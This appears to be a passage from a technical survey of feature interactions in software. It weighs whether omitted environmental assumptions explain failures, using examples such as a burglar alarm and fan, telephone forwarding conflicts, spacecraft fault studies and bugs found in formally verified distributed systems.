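Deleting the axiom removes the absurdity, but it also removes most of what anyone could prove. Suppose Dana sets a forwarding number on Monday and doesn't touch it again. Without a statement of what else can change the number, no one can prove that her calls still go there on Tuesday.

"Changing the greeting leaves the forwarding number alone" remains true after the new feature is added, which makes the 180 separate frame statements look safer. But a proof about Tuesday also needs a complete list of the procedures that ran since Monday, and the new feature can add entries to that list. The clause "and nothing else" now applies to the description of what happened instead of the description of the variable. A frame statement can also be false. If some third component cancels the forwarding whenever the greeting changes, then changing the greeting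 indirectly affects the forwarding number.

An engineer who has all the specifications can generate the closure axioms again after each component is added. If the new component changes 2 of the 20 variables, 18 axioms still hold, and so does every proof that used only those 18. The engineer has to repeat only the proofs that cite the other two. This saves work, but it requires one person or organisation to hold all the specifications. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002), in *Feature Interaction*, a review of research on telephone services, observe that in a market with many suppliers, no one has this overall knowledge or can change what others have supplied.

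Programmers can also make a closure axiom true by construction if they put a variable inside a module and let only that module's procedures access it. Bredereke, following older work on this technique, defines the interface between modules as the set of assumptions they make about each other, including assumptions about behaviour. If the forwarding number is private to one module, the login feature can't overwrite it directly. But the login feature can still call SetForward and send Dana's calls somewhere she didn't choose on Monday, even though the axiom remains true. The technique doesn't work for physical quantities, because no programming language can make the air in a room private to the alarm.

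Calder and colleagues, like Bredereke, hold that new features nearly always modify the basic telephone service. They credit Hugo Velthuijsen with first describing the difficulty this causes for formal methods. In 1995, Velthuijsen proposed non-monotonic logics as the remedy. Seven years later, most researchers in the field still used monotonic logic and added special techniques for the places where a feature overrides the basic service.

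Hall (1998), in *Feature Combination and Interaction Detection via Foreground/Background Models*, divides behaviour into foreground and background, a technique that Calder and colleagues regard as a notable contribution. The designers of voice mail, for example, can't simulate it without also describing an ordinary call that rings until somebody answers, but they don't care about the details of that call. If call forwarding sends the call elsewhere before it rings, it contradicts the background of the voice mail description, and a simple consistency check would report an interaction. Hall's distinction lets the engineer recognise many such reports as spurious, because one feature's foreground has merely changed another feature's background.

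The method depends on placing each statement correctly. The alarm's foreground is its call to the police, and a designer could easily put "only burglars cause movement" in the background, as an ordinary fact about the world. When the fan causes movement, it contradicts only the alarm's background. An engineer who dismissed every conflict with a background statement would therefore dismiss the false alarm too, even though the alarm's requirement depends on that statement. A statement's position in the model doesn't show whether a requirement depends on it.

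Calder and colleagues link the frame problem to the level of detail an author chooses. Too little detail leaves open what a feature doesn't change, and too much can produce false reports. For example, if two features' descriptions put a pair of internal messages in different orders, a tool will report a conflict that no customer could notice. The review offers no rule for finding the right level, and it describes most published results from formal methods as demonstrations that an approach can work.

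It also quotes Hoover and Rochefort, who blame many feature interactions on initial "accidental" correctness. A feature is accidentally correct when it works at first because circumstances happen to suit it, without anyone having had to understand which circumstances it needs. The alarm, for example, was accidentally correct in every house without a fan.

### Two meanings of "incomplete"

Critics often call a specification incomplete when it omits a response. Engineers of control systems use a strict version of this test, in which the specification must define what the machine does in every state for every possible input, and what it does if an expected input never comes. An alarm with three states (off, on and calling) and four inputs (the householder presses the switch, the sensor registers movement, the police answer, the police hang up) has 12 combinations of state and input. Including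 what happens in each state when no input arrives for a minute brings the total to 15 cases. If the designer lists these in a table, a program can search it for empty cells, which might show that nobody decided what the alarm should do if the police never answer.

This table can be complete and still omit an assumption the alarm depends on. When the alarm is on and the sensor registers movement, the table's response is "call the police", as the designer intended. That response relies on the premise that only burglars cause movement, which isn't in the table. An engineer can therefore check for missing responses, find none, and learn nothing about what the responses assume about the house.

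The proof that Zave and Jackson demand can expose a missing premise, but only if the requirement can't be proved without it. If the customer asks only that every burglar cause a call, the proof succeeds without this premise.

Both tests also depend on the vocabulary the author chose. A table has columns only for the inputs that somebody named, and a proof covers only the properties that the vocabulary can express. *Toward Methodical Discovery and Handling of Hidden Assumptions in Complex Systems* (Harel, Aßmann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car whose specification mentions road lanes but never their width. The specification still determines how the car behaves in narrow lanes, because a rule for "lanes" applies to all lanes, so the car will behave the same way in a wide lane and a narrow one.

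Leaving out a variable amounts to claiming that it never makes a difference. If lanes come in three widths, each row of the old table covers three situations and gives the same response for all of them. The table is still complete, since every situation has a response, but some of those responses may be wrong.

Harel and colleagues hold that engineers can judge completeness only relative to an accepted scope and level of abstraction. They also observe that an expert who studies a diagram is likely to check whether the boxes and arrows it shows are correct, but very little in the diagram would prompt the expert to ask whether a whole component or a kind of outside event is missing. As Calder and colleagues say, a formal description forces its author to make assumptions explicit, but this applies only to assumptions that can be expressed in the description's terms.

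### How notation and encapsulation hide assumptions

Harel and colleagues focus less on careless teams than on assumptions that go unstated even when people work carefully. They sort these assumptions by who is unaware of them, and their groups largely match the three ways an assumption can be missing in the alarm example. Their catalogue of how the means of describing a system hide assumptions adds more than this grouping does.

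Encapsulation, which hides a component's inner workings behind an interface, is the reason most relevant to feature interactions. An interface usually lists the operations that others can call, but it often omits the conditions and shared variables that the component relies on, its side effects, and its dependence on other programs running at the same time. This leaves the component's user with less to learn, which is the purpose of encapsulation, but the same user would need the omitted facts when connecting the component to others.

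State diagrams hide assumptions about how states combine and how long changes take. If an engineer draws one diagram of an alarm as "on" or "off" and another of a fan as "running" or "stopped", the two diagrams imply four combinations, none of which appears on the page. Ten such devices imply 1,024. The diagrams also imply that every combination is either safe or impossible, although nobody may have checked. An arrow between two states implies that the change is instantaneous, but a handbrake takes time to release, and the designer may have to decide what happens if the driver changes her mind halfway.

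Categories cause trouble when something belongs to two of them. A traffic simulation might divide objects into road users and stationary obstacles and count houses as obstacles, but Harel and colleagues point out that a house on the back of a truck is a road user.

Other assumptions come from the grammar of a specification language. If the language's only sentence form is "whenever condition C holds, do A", authors can't directly write "after event E, do A", so they use a workaround that readers may misunderstand. Even when the form fits, a rule can mean more than its author intended. Given the rule "whenever the fuel tank is less than half full, order fuel", a system may order fuel many times, depending on how often it evaluates the rule, because the condition stays true until the truck arrives. The author may have expected only one order because the delivery fills the tank.

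The order of actions becomes a bigger problem when people combine components. Suppose one rule is "after E, do A" and another is "after E, do B". Neither rule determines whether A comes before B, so the order may depend on the language, for example on whether it runs rules in the order they appear in the source files. Each team can then test its own rule successfully, but the behaviour of the combination depends on how somebody arranged the files.

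Some assumptions are spread throughout a program rather than written in one place. The software of a self-driving car designed for countries where people drive on the right may depend on that fact in hundreds of separate rules, with no single line that a reader could find and question. A missing check can be just as hard to interpret. If a program checks a condition in one place but not in another, a reviewer can't tell whether the programmer thought the condition was always true there, always false, or irrelevant, or simply forgot it. Constants are a milder case. With a 30-second time limit, a reader can see the assumption that 30 seconds is a good value, but may miss the assumption that the same value suits every place where the program uses it.

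Harel and colleagues also mention the passage of time. A fact can seem too obvious to write down at the start of a project, and ten years later, when different people maintain the system for different customers, nobody knows it.

This catalogue is a first outline of a taxonomy, supported by invented examples and a few well-known accidents. It has no counts of how often each kind of hiding leads to a failure, so it can't settle which deserves the most attention. But diligence alone probably wouldn't solve the problem, since several entries are side effects of features that engineers value in their notations, such as brevity and the freedom to ignore details.

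### The case for leaving things out

Harel and colleagues concede that hidden assumptions are often useful. A cheap electronic gadget obviously isn't meant for harsh conditions or bright sunlight, and its makers save effort by not documenting this. A business program that stops with an error message relies on someone to read the message and act on it. Stating such an assumption takes work, because somebody has to discuss it, document it and perhaps redesign the product.

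McCarthy makes a more fundamental defence in *Missionaries and Cannibals*, a section of his work on circumscription named after a well-known puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals want to cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals will eat the missionaries if they outnumber them on either bank. McCarthy imagines a solver who proposes walking upstream and using a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor excludes. After the setter excludes bridges, the solver suggests a helicopter. When the setter reveals the official solution, the solver objects that the boat might leak or have no oars.

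The solver reasons correctly but is impossible to work with. McCarthy argues that the setter can't rule out every objection by adding exclusions, and that people solve the puzzle without them. Similarly, no one could finish writing a specification for a reader who assumed nothing by default, and a programmer who had to prove that no possible obstacle was present before relying on a procedure would never call one.

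Circumscription is McCarthy's attempt to capture what sensible readers do. It lets a reader conjecture that things of a certain kind exist only if the known facts require them to. The rule about the boat becomes "a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it". If no known fact requires such an obstacle to exist, the reader concludes that there is none, which rules out leaks, missing oars and sea monsters at once. The drawback is that the language needs a word for the "something" that may be wrong with a boat. The setter can later add that the boat leaks without contradicting the text, but it then no longer follows that the boat can cross.

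Some people have suggested assigning a low probability to a bridge instead. McCarthy replies that people picture the normal case before they have thought of any alternatives to assign probabilities to. The same applies to software. An engineer who estimates that the telephone line is busy once in a thousand calls has already thought of the busy line, but the fan causes damage because the engineer hasn't thought of it.

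McCarthy also draws a distinction that limits his own defence. In a puzzle, the setter guarantees that nothing else exists. Someone who really meets six people on a river bank can only conjecture this, and a cautious person looks around for a bridge or a leak. A company that writes all the features of its telephone switch, and keeps a full list of what each one changes, is close to the position of the puzzle setter. A householder who buys an alarm and a fan from different makers has no such guarantee, like the person on the river bank.

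Defaults are usually true only in the sense that they have usually held under the conditions in which people have used the component so far. The assumption that only burglars cause movement in an empty house was an excellent default for alarms until they were connected to home automation, which can start moving devices when nobody is home. People add components to change how a system behaves, so defaults that predate an addition are most likely to be out of date in the combined system. Default reasoning can withdraw an outdated conclusion only if somebody has entered the fact that overturns it.

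## Are omitted assumptions the common cause or one cause among several?

The alarm and the fan support the omitted-assumption view, because whoever installed both could have foreseen the problem from one written sentence, "only burglars cause movement". Researchers disagree about how many interactions are like this one. Some attribute most interactions to wrong assumptions, others attribute them to whatever the components share, and still others list assumptions as one of several causes.

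### The case for assumptions

In *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, Christian Kästner, Eunsuk Kang and Sven Apel blame wrong assumptions for failures between components. They support this with examples rather than a count, and they don't think carelessness is the main problem. Nobody can keep a whole complex system in mind, so engineers divide it into parts and simplify. They often know that a simplification is false in some cases and hope to catch any problems when they put the parts together. Calder and colleagues are more guarded. They recommend formal descriptions partly because incorrect or ambiguous assumptions are "often a source of interactions".

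The explanation fits machine learning less well, where engineers train a component on examples instead of writing rules for it. Kästner and colleagues describe a system that uses three trained models to caption photographs. The first lists the objects in the picture, the second writes 500 sentences with those words, and the third chooses the one that best fits the picture. For a picture of a teddy bear and a keyboard, the system's caption put the bear on top of a computer that wasn't there. When experimenters corrected the list of objects by hand, the caption got worse, describing a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear. Perhaps the second model rated a person with glasses as more plausible than a bear with glasses.

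Some models may learn to compensate for common mistakes in their input. They then depend on those mistakes continuing, though nobody chose that condition and no document mentions it. But a learned component has only a general aim and a score on test examples, with no specification that separates right outputs from wrong ones. Everything it depends on is therefore unstated, so calling one condition "omitted" doesn't identify it as the cause. Kästner and colleagues consider this a difference of degree, since most specifications of ordinary software are also informal and partial. But with ordinary software, people can in principle write the missing specification when a dispute arises, and then decide which component is at fault.

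### The case for shared context

Nhlabatsi, Laney and Nuseibeh (2009) argue in *Feature Interaction as a Context Sharing Problem* that features interact primarily because they share context, meaning the part of the environment that a feature relies on (W in the Zave–Jackson scheme). To support this, they write each feature as an entailment and trace interactions to what the two sets of domain assumptions, W1 and W2, have in common. They also review the literature on sources of interactions and conclude that even inconsistent requirements ultimately show up in something shared. Finally, they find that sharing is central to the published classifications.

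The same researchers had given a persuasive example in *Feature interaction: the security threat from within software systems* (2008). One feature has to record on a DVD recorder and another has to play a disc, but the recorder can't do both at once. Nobody can tell that the two requirements are incompatible without knowing that both features use the same recorder. Adding a second recorder would solve the problem without changing the requirements.

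Sharing alone is not enough to explain the failures, however. All the features on Dana's line share her telephone, so an engineer who treated sharing as a fault would have to reject every combination of them. The alarm and the fan present the opposite problem, because W1 and W2 share nothing on paper until somebody adds the missing sentence about the fan and the sensor.

A shared resource and an unstated assumption often explain the same failure. *'Feature' Interactions Outside a Telecom Domain* (Blair, Blair and colleagues, 2001) quotes Plath and Ryan, who describe two features that manipulate the same entities and so violate assumptions that the other features rely on. The paper's own example is a mobile device with separate programs for managing power and network capacity. When the battery runs low, the power manager asks applications to postpone using the network. The network manager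 then detects the unused capacity and tells the applications to use it. The programs share the network connection, and the network manager's unwritten assumption is that unused capacity is free for anyone to use. An engineer who knows only that the programs share the connection knows where to look for the fault but still has to find out what it is.

### The case for several causes

Several researchers use a list of causes from a benchmark that Cameron and five colleagues published in 1994 for Bellcore, a research company that served American telephone companies. The benchmark lets researchers test their methods on the same 23 interactions. Bredereke reproduces its three categories of causes in *Feature Orientation Considered Harmful?*. One is the violation of feature assumptions, such as those about naming, available data or who controls a call. Another is the limits of the network, such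 as the few signals that a customer's telephone can send. The third is problems that occur in any distributed system, in which several computers work at once, such as competition for resources and bad timing.

A timing problem in the benchmark shows why its compilers kept this category separate. One feature lets a caller who finds a line busy ask the switch to ring when the line becomes free. Another lets people call back whoever called them last. Suppose Alice has asked for the first feature and Bob asks for the second when he hangs up. The switch tries to connect each to the other, finds both lines busy and gives up. The same thing can happen if both try again. It is more natural to say that two calls started at once, though one could also say that each feature assumed the other person wasn't calling at that moment.

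Kolberg and Magill checked the benchmark against Tina, a proposed new architecture for telephone networks. Bredereke reports that several interactions were still possible, caused by violated assumptions or conflicting goals. The limits of the old network may therefore have been a temporary cause, while at least these two causes remained in the new design.

The labels are less firm than such lists suggest. For example, one telephone feature displays the caller's number, and another hides unlisted numbers. Bredereke describes this as a conflict of goals. The 2008 survey puts it under violated assumptions, because the display assumes that the number is available. Yet the survey puts a nearly identical pair of features under conflicting goals. It also describes a car that locks its doors against thieves but unlocks them after a blow to the front bumper, so that passengers can escape a crash.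 A thief can open the car by hitting the bumper with a hammer. The survey labels this inconsistent requirements, but "only a crash strikes the bumper" is as much an omitted assumption as "only burglars cause movement".

### Restating Zave's eight causes

If one cause can have several labels, perhaps every cause is an omitted assumption under another name. Zave's list of eight common causes can be used to test this. She gives causes and examples separately, so the pairing below is approximate. Two of the examples, the hidden number and the pizza chain, come from Bredereke.

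| Cause | Example | Unwritten assumption | After somebody writes it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A special feature makes an exception to a general one | A do-not-disturb feature turns away a caller whose calls the subscriber wanted forwarded | All callers should get the same treatment | Somebody still has to rank the features |
| People who communicate have conflicting goals | One person displays callers' numbers, and a caller hides hers | Callers are willing to reveal their numbers | One of the two still loses |
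| One condition has several treatments | Call waiting and call forwarding both apply to a busy line | No other feature handles a busy line | Somebody still has to rank the features |
| One feature fills a role to which another refers | Forwarding replaces Alice's number with Bob's, so Carol's block on Alice fails | The number on a call belongs to the person calling | The designer can keep the original number |
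| A protocol for two parties serves more | Carol adds a third person to a call, but the network discards the ringing tone as an error | No ringing tones arrive once people are talking | The designer can let the tone through |
| Technology changes | Call waiting interrupts the picture of a video call as well as the sound | A call consists only of sound | The designer can hold only the sound |
| Features compete for a resource | Call screening uses up the one database query allowed per call, so the switch can't find the nearest branch of a pizza chain | A query is available when the feature needs it | The engineer can foresee the shortage, but still has to allow more queries |
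| One signal has several meanings | A conference system mistakes a recorded "please wait" for a person answering and asks for a code | Only people answer calls | The designer can wait for a person |

The causes involving roles, two-party protocols, technology and ambiguous signals fit the omitted-assumption view well. In each case the unstated assumption is false, and if it had been written down, a designer who read it could have written a program that satisfied everybody. Competition for a resource fits only partly, because stating the assumption would warn designers of the shortage but wouldn't end it.

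The other three causes are harder to explain as omitted assumptions. "All callers should get the same treatment" states a wish rather than a fact about the environment, so it belongs with the requirements in Zave and Jackson's scheme. The sentence about the busy line concerns only other features, and the engineer lacks a priority rule. The caller who hides her number is in conflict with the person she calls, however fully both describe what they want. The view therefore fits about half of Zave's causes well, but her list gives no frequencies, so we can't infer from it what share of interactions the view explains.

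### When Alice calls Bob

Conflicting goals are the hardest of the eight to attribute to omitted assumptions. Suppose Alice has barred calls from her telephone to Carol, and Bob forwards his calls to Carol. Alice calls Bob. If the switch forwards the call, Alice's bar fails, and if it doesn't, Bob's forwarding fails.

*Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions* (Au and Atlee, 1997) makes the best case for an omitted assumption here. The screening feature checks the number Alice dialled, which is Bob's, against her list of barred numbers. It relies on the switch connecting her only to people whose numbers it has screened. Au and Atlee write this condition as an assertion, a statement that a tool can check in every state of the system, and forwarding makes it false. They also describe a subscriber who forwards her own line to a barred number and then reaches it by calling herself.

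A designer who had seen the assertion could make the switch screen the final number instead of the dialled one. That would protect Alice, but Bob's caller would no longer reach Carol. The two wishes still conflict even though every relevant fact has been written down.

Goals that conflict only in certain circumstances have a precise definition. Van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier (1998), in *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering*, introduced the idea under the name divergence. Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues (2016), in *Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking*, explain it with a pump that keeps a mine dry. The pump must not run when there is methane, because it could cause an explosion. With m for methane, h for high water and p for a running pump, the goals are:

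- G1: □(m → ○¬p). Whenever there is methane, the pump is off at the next moment.
- G2: □(h → ○p). Whenever the water is high, the pump is on at the next moment.

The square means "always" and the circle "at the next moment". The goals are consistent, since a mine without methane can satisfy both, but they can't both hold if methane and high water ever occur together. This circumstance, ◇(h ∧ m), where the diamond means "at some time", is a boundary condition. In general, goals diverge if a boundary condition exists that meets three requirements:

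1. Together with the facts about the environment and all the goals, it produces a contradiction.
2. If any one goal is left out, the contradiction disappears.
3. It isn't simply the negation of the goals taken together.

Alice's case meets the definition. One goal is that the switch never connects Alice to Carol, and the other is that it connects everybody who calls Bob to Carol. The boundary condition is that Alice calls Bob at some time. If she does, the goals contradict each other, but either goal alone can still hold. The condition isn't just the negation of the goals, because Alice's goal could fail without a call to Bob, for example if Carol's number were missing from her list.

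Engineers resolve a divergence by changing the goals. Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues (2023), in *ACoRe*, describe two published resolutions for the mine. One requires the pump to run only when the water is high and there is no methane. The other requires it to stop only when there is methane and the water isn't high. Both leave the statement about the environment, which describes how pumping lowers the water, unchanged. Both are valid in their logic, so somebody has to decide whether to risk an explosion or a flood. Carvalho and colleagues also built a program that searches for such resolutions, and it found some for all 25 specifications they tried.

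Some apparent conflicts disappear when people describe their wishes more exactly. Suppose Alice's phone bars calls to Carol, but Alice calls Bob, who forwards his calls to Carol. If Alice doesn't want to talk to Carol, the conflict is real. If her employer barred Carol's number to save money, and Bob pays for the forwarded part of the call, there may be no conflict. Bredereke examined a similar clash, in which Carol blocks Alice while Bob forwards to Carol, and found that it depended on what "caller" meant. He rewrote the requirements to distinguish a telephone, a human being and a role such as secretary, with separate features for blocking devices and blocking roles. This removed the clash between blocking and forwarding, but his tool gave a warning about the two blocking features. On inspection they contradicted each other, so he had to add another feature to resolve the contradiction.

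An email example, which the 2008 survey takes from Hall, is even harder to explain by omitted assumptions. A group address forwards each message to every member. One member is on holiday and has set up an automatic reply, which goes to the group address. The group address forwards the reply to everyone, including the absent member, whose program replies again, and so on without end. Both features meet their requirements exactly, so neither lacked a condition that it needed. Nobody had written a requirement for the whole system, such as one that a single message must not produce an endless series.

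### Is the view empty?

The opposite complaint is that the view can explain anything. If a component works alone but fails in the presence of another, it evidently needed the other to be absent, and its description didn't mention this. The failure can therefore be attributed to an omitted assumption. The same argument works for any interaction that violates a component's requirement, including interactions nobody has discovered yet, so no observation could count against the theory. An engineer couldn't use it either, because a component that had to be alone would be useless in a system of components.

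The third requirement in the definition of divergence guards against a similar emptiness. Without it, almost any two unrelated goals would diverge. "The pump is off when there is methane" and "the lights are on at night" would conflict under the condition "at least one of these goals fails". But the safeguard is easy to evade. The negation of the two pump goals is:

- ◇(h ∧ ○¬p) ∨ ◇(m ∧ ○p)

*Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals* (2022) gives the following as a valid boundary condition:

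- (h ∧ ○¬p) ∨ ◇(m ∧ ○p)

The two formulas differ by one diamond. In the second, the failure to pump must come at the very start instead of at any time. The second formula satisfies the definition, although it amounts to little more than "one of the goals has failed" and doesn't include the dangerous combination of methane and high water.

Supporters of the omitted-assumption view can defend a narrower version of it, in which an omission explains a failure only if someone could have stated the assumption without naming the other component, and if stating it would have changed the design or a check. The network manager's omission meets both requirements. "Unused capacity is free for anyone to use" doesn't mention the power manager, and a designer who read it might have let applications mark capacity as intentionally unused.

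WordPress, a blogging program that users can extend with plugins, is a harder test. One plugin replaces the marker "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and another replaces ":]" with a smiling face. If the smiley plugin runs first, it destroys the end of the marker and no forecast appears. Kästner and colleagues doubt that specifying each plugin better on its own is possible. If each plugin assumed that it received the original post, nobody could combine them. If each had to allow for every possible earlier change, its makers could promise nothing about the user's post.

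A middle course, however, is to state only that the weather plugin needs its markers to arrive unaltered. This statement doesn't mention smileys, but anyone who installs a plugin that rewrites text can use it to check whether the markers survive. If they don't, running the weather plugin first solves the problem. The case therefore passes both parts of the reply.

"No other feature handles a busy line" doesn't pass, because it is only about other features. But the rule against naming the other component is easy to evade, like the rule against negated goals. "Nothing hangs from the ceiling and turns when the room is hot" doesn't name the fan but describes almost nothing else. The second part of the reply is harder to evade but also harder to apply, because it depends on what a designer would have done. After an accident, almost any sentence seems like one that a sensible person would have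 acted on. A stricter test would require a condition that somebody could have checked before the other component existed. "Only burglars cause movement" passes, since an installer can look for draughts and loose curtains in a house without a fan.

This restriction makes the view falsifiable, and as a claim about all interactions, the view is false. The email loop and the busy line are both counterexamples. An omitted assumption explains only part of Alice's case. It explains why the switch connected her to Carol although nobody had decided that it should, but not why either she or Bob must be disappointed.

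### Words and remedies

Much of the dispute over whether shared context or omitted assumptions cause these failures is about wording. An engineer may say that the power manager and the network manager share a connection, or that one of them misreads unused capacity. Either way, the engineer has to find what the two programs have in common and write down what each assumes about it. The hidden telephone number can also be described in two ways, as a conflict of goals if the analysis starts with the two people or as a violated assumption if it starts with the display.

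The dispute over conflicting goals matters in practice because documentation cannot settle what people should get when they want incompatible things. Van Lamsweerde (2000), in *Requirements Engineering in the Year 00*, observes that conflicts between requirements often come from the different viewpoints of the people involved. In one procedure he describes, engineers identify these people and their goals, record where the goals conflict, and negotiate until everybody accepts a common set. Bredereke's compromise for unlisted callers is of this kind, with the display showing 1-111-1111-1111 instead of the real number.

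People who agree about the cause can still disagree about the remedy. Kästner and colleagues blame wrong assumptions, but they think designing for unforeseen interactions is a stronger defence than better specifications. One method is isolation, as on Android phones, where applications can't read each other's files. Another is a default rule for settling conflicts. In a self-driving car, cruise control, emergency braking and the map may each produce a target speed, and the car can always use the lowest. Engineers can adopt this rule without knowing which components will disagree or why. The rule does rely on the assumption that slower is safer, which would be false for a car halfway across a railway crossing.

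Android also asks the user by default when several applications could respond to the same request. A telephone company could do the same for Alice by playing a recorded message that her call is about to go to Carol and letting her choose whether to continue. But she would also learn where Bob sends his calls, which he may prefer to keep private.

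## What do studies of real failures show?

Measuring how often omitted assumptions cause failures requires collecting real faults and sorting them by cause. Several engineers have done this for spacecraft, and one group of researchers has done it for programs with a formal proof. Most of them used their own categories and weren't testing the view that omitted assumptions cause failures, so applying their figures to that view takes some interpretation.

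### Faults in spacecraft software

In 1993, Robyn Lutz published an analysis of errors in the software of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a summary of her paper under the same title, reports a sample of 87 errors from Voyager and 122 from Galileo, all with potentially significant or catastrophic effects. Engineers found these errors during integration and system testing, when they ran the parts together, before the errors caused any accidents.

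Lutz asked three questions about each error: what was wrong in the program, what human mistake led to it, and what weakness in the project made that mistake likely. At the first step she distinguished four kinds of fault:

- behavioural faults, in which the software performs a required function incorrectly;
- operating faults, in which a required operation is missing, often a check that incoming data are reasonable;
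- conditional faults, in which a condition or limit has the wrong value;
- interface faults, in which the software interacts incorrectly with other components.

Behavioural faults made up 52% of the Voyager errors and 47% of the Galileo errors. Interface faults are one of the other three kinds, so they made up at most about half of the errors in either project.

In the second step, Lutz found that interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between a development team and other people, often systems engineers, and only rarely from misunderstandings within a team. In the third, Lutz found that behind these faults were undocumented hardware behaviour and interface specifications that nobody had written or passed on. In many of these cases, somebody in the project probably knew the missing fact, so the remedy would be to get it to the right person. Lutz recommends informal communication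 between teams so that a project can divide responsibility without dividing knowledge of the system, though this is hard to combine with strict encapsulation.

The other three kinds of fault came mainly from mistakes in recognising or understanding requirements. In nearly half of the safety-related errors of this sort, a requirement was missing. That figure doesn't show how many of the errors came from unstated assumptions. If a program has no check for an impossible sensor reading, one engineer may say that the requirement for a check was missing, and another that the programmers assumed the sensor would never give such a reading. Both descriptions are correct, but Lutz's categories record only the first. A requirement can also be missing because nobody asked the customer what the software should do.

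Her sample also affects the result because it contains only errors that survived until late in testing. Mistakes within one team's code are easier to find earlier, when the team tests its own part, so misunderstandings between teams probably make up a larger share of the late errors than of all errors.

Ordinary programming mistakes were also in the minority in other spaceflight data. NASA (2013) describes an improvement exercise in which engineers identified 130 root causes of their software problems. They traced most of them to a poor understanding of the requirements and design of "a function or interface", not to coding errors. The account concludes that "it's all about the interfaces", but the figure doesn't support this because it counts functions and interfaces together.

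NASA (2023) compiled 55 serious software failures in aerospace. In 22 of them (40%), the necessary code was absent, either because a requirement was missing or because a situation arose that nobody had anticipated. Only 18% arose in the programming itself. Lorraine Prokop describes the categories in *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (2023), and in a related paper she gives 16% for traditional programming errors.

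Missing code resembles an omitted assumption more than a programming slip does, because a program that doesn't handle some situation works until that situation arises. But the share due to omitted assumptions could be higher or lower than 40%, because that figure includes functions that somebody forgot to ask for and leaves out code that runs as written but depends on a condition that has become false.

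Projects also keep finding such gaps after launch. Lutz and Mikulski (2003) searched the anomaly reports of seven spacecraft for unplanned, critical changes to requirements. In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (2004), they criticise the idea that a good process can establish all requirements early, because engineers of complicated systems keep discovering requirements after deployment. The first two Zave–Jackson conditions, a full set of requirements and confirmed domain knowledge, are therefore hard to meet before the system is in use.

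### Bugs in programs with a proof

Assumptions are easier to identify as the cause of a failure when the system has a machine-checked proof. If such a system still misbehaves, an assumption about its environment is false, the specification doesn't express what users want, or the checking tool has a fault.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three such systems: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers, which keep the copies consistent by following a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages. The verified code depends on a thin unverified layer, the shim, to send messages over the network and write to disk.

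The researchers read the code and documentation, compared the systems with each other, and ran tests with network and disk faults. They found 16 bugs: 11 in the shim layer, two in specifications and three in the tools that check the proofs. They found none in the protocols, although they spent more than eight months on the work and looked specifically for protocol bugs.

All the shim bugs were mismatches between what the shim did and what the verified code needed from it. Six of them show the range:

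| System | What the programmers relied on | What can happen instead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdi | One read from the network returns a whole request | It returns only part of the request | The server crashes |
| Verdi | Every entry in the log on disk is complete | The server crashes while writing an entry | The server crashes again whenever it restarts |
| Verdi | If the server can't open its saved data, there are none | Too many files are open at that moment | The server answers as if earlier operations had never happened |
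| Verdi | A message can have any size | A server that missed about 2,500 requests needs a message above the limit | The server that tries to send it stops answering clients |
| Chapar | The network delivers a message only once | It delivers an old message again | Old data overwrite newer data |
| Chapar | If sending a message fails, none of it remains | The first part stays in a buffer and joins a later message | Other servers store data that no client sent |

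Not all of these assumptions were unstated in the strict sense. The algorithms behind Chapar assume a reliable network. When Fonseca and colleagues reported the bugs, the developers replied that their guarantee holds if the communication properties stated in their formal model hold. But they had used UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. The proof was valid under the stated assumption, but the developers had not compared that assumption with the network on which the program ran.

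The leftover data in the buffer, by contrast, come from a function in the standard library of OCaml, the programming language in which Chapar's server runs. The function's documentation didn't mention this behaviour, so even a Chapar programmer who had read all the documentation would not have known about it. OCaml's developers confirmed the problem only after the researchers reported it.

A Verdi server also ran out of memory and crashed when listing the entries missed by another server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The function responsible came from verified code, but the proof covered no property that involved memory, so it required no assumption that enough would be available.

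IronFleet's specification also had a gap. A client that gets no answer may resend its request, so the server has to recognise the repeat and carry out the request only once. IronFleet's program did this, but its specification didn't require it. The researchers disabled the safeguard by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. They also proved that the specification allowed a single operation on a simple counter to leave it at any value. The developers said they had known about the omission and didn't regard it as a bug, because their definition of consistency didn't include this property. They added a comment to the source code. Someone who builds a payment service on IronFleet could still easily assume that each request is guaranteed to be carried out only once.

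Two of the tool bugs combined much as interacting features do. The prover supplied with IronFleet crashed because its package contained incompatible library files. The program that started the prover read only the first message of the output, so it missed the second, which reported the crash. The program then reported that the software had passed, as it would have for any software.

This study supports the omitted-assumption view better than the spacecraft figures do, because the researchers identified the false assumption behind individual bugs rather than only categorising them. But the sample is small and consists of research prototypes. The researchers also searched for bugs by listing what each system assumed and looking for functions that might be missing or wrong, which made them more likely to find false assumptions.

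The absence of protocol bugs among the 11 could be luck. Fonseca and colleagues sorted 555 bug reports from four unverified systems over one year. Of these, 390 concerned storage on a single server or management tools, which the prototypes mostly lack. Another 58 concerned communication, recovery, logging or the protocol, and 12 of those, about a fifth, were protocol bugs. At that rate, 11 bugs would include about two in the protocol. The long search that found no protocol bugs is better evidence than this comparison of bug counts, which Fonseca and colleagues warn against because the systems and search methods differ so much.

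Derek Jones raised another objection on a mailing list for safety engineers, in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). He wanted a comparison with systems checked by other techniques, to see which technique gives the most reliable software for the same resources. His objection concerns the value of proofs and doesn't challenge the finding about where the bugs were. If a team verifies most of its code, the remaining bugs will tend to be in what it didn't verify, even if assumptions were a minor cause of failure before verification.

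The researchers used their experience to write tests for the boundary of the verified code. The tests duplicate and reorder messages, interrupt writes to disk and return false errors. They detect 13 of the 16 bugs, but the researchers designed them after finding those bugs, so this isn't an estimate of how many unknown bugs the tests would catch.

### Ariane 501

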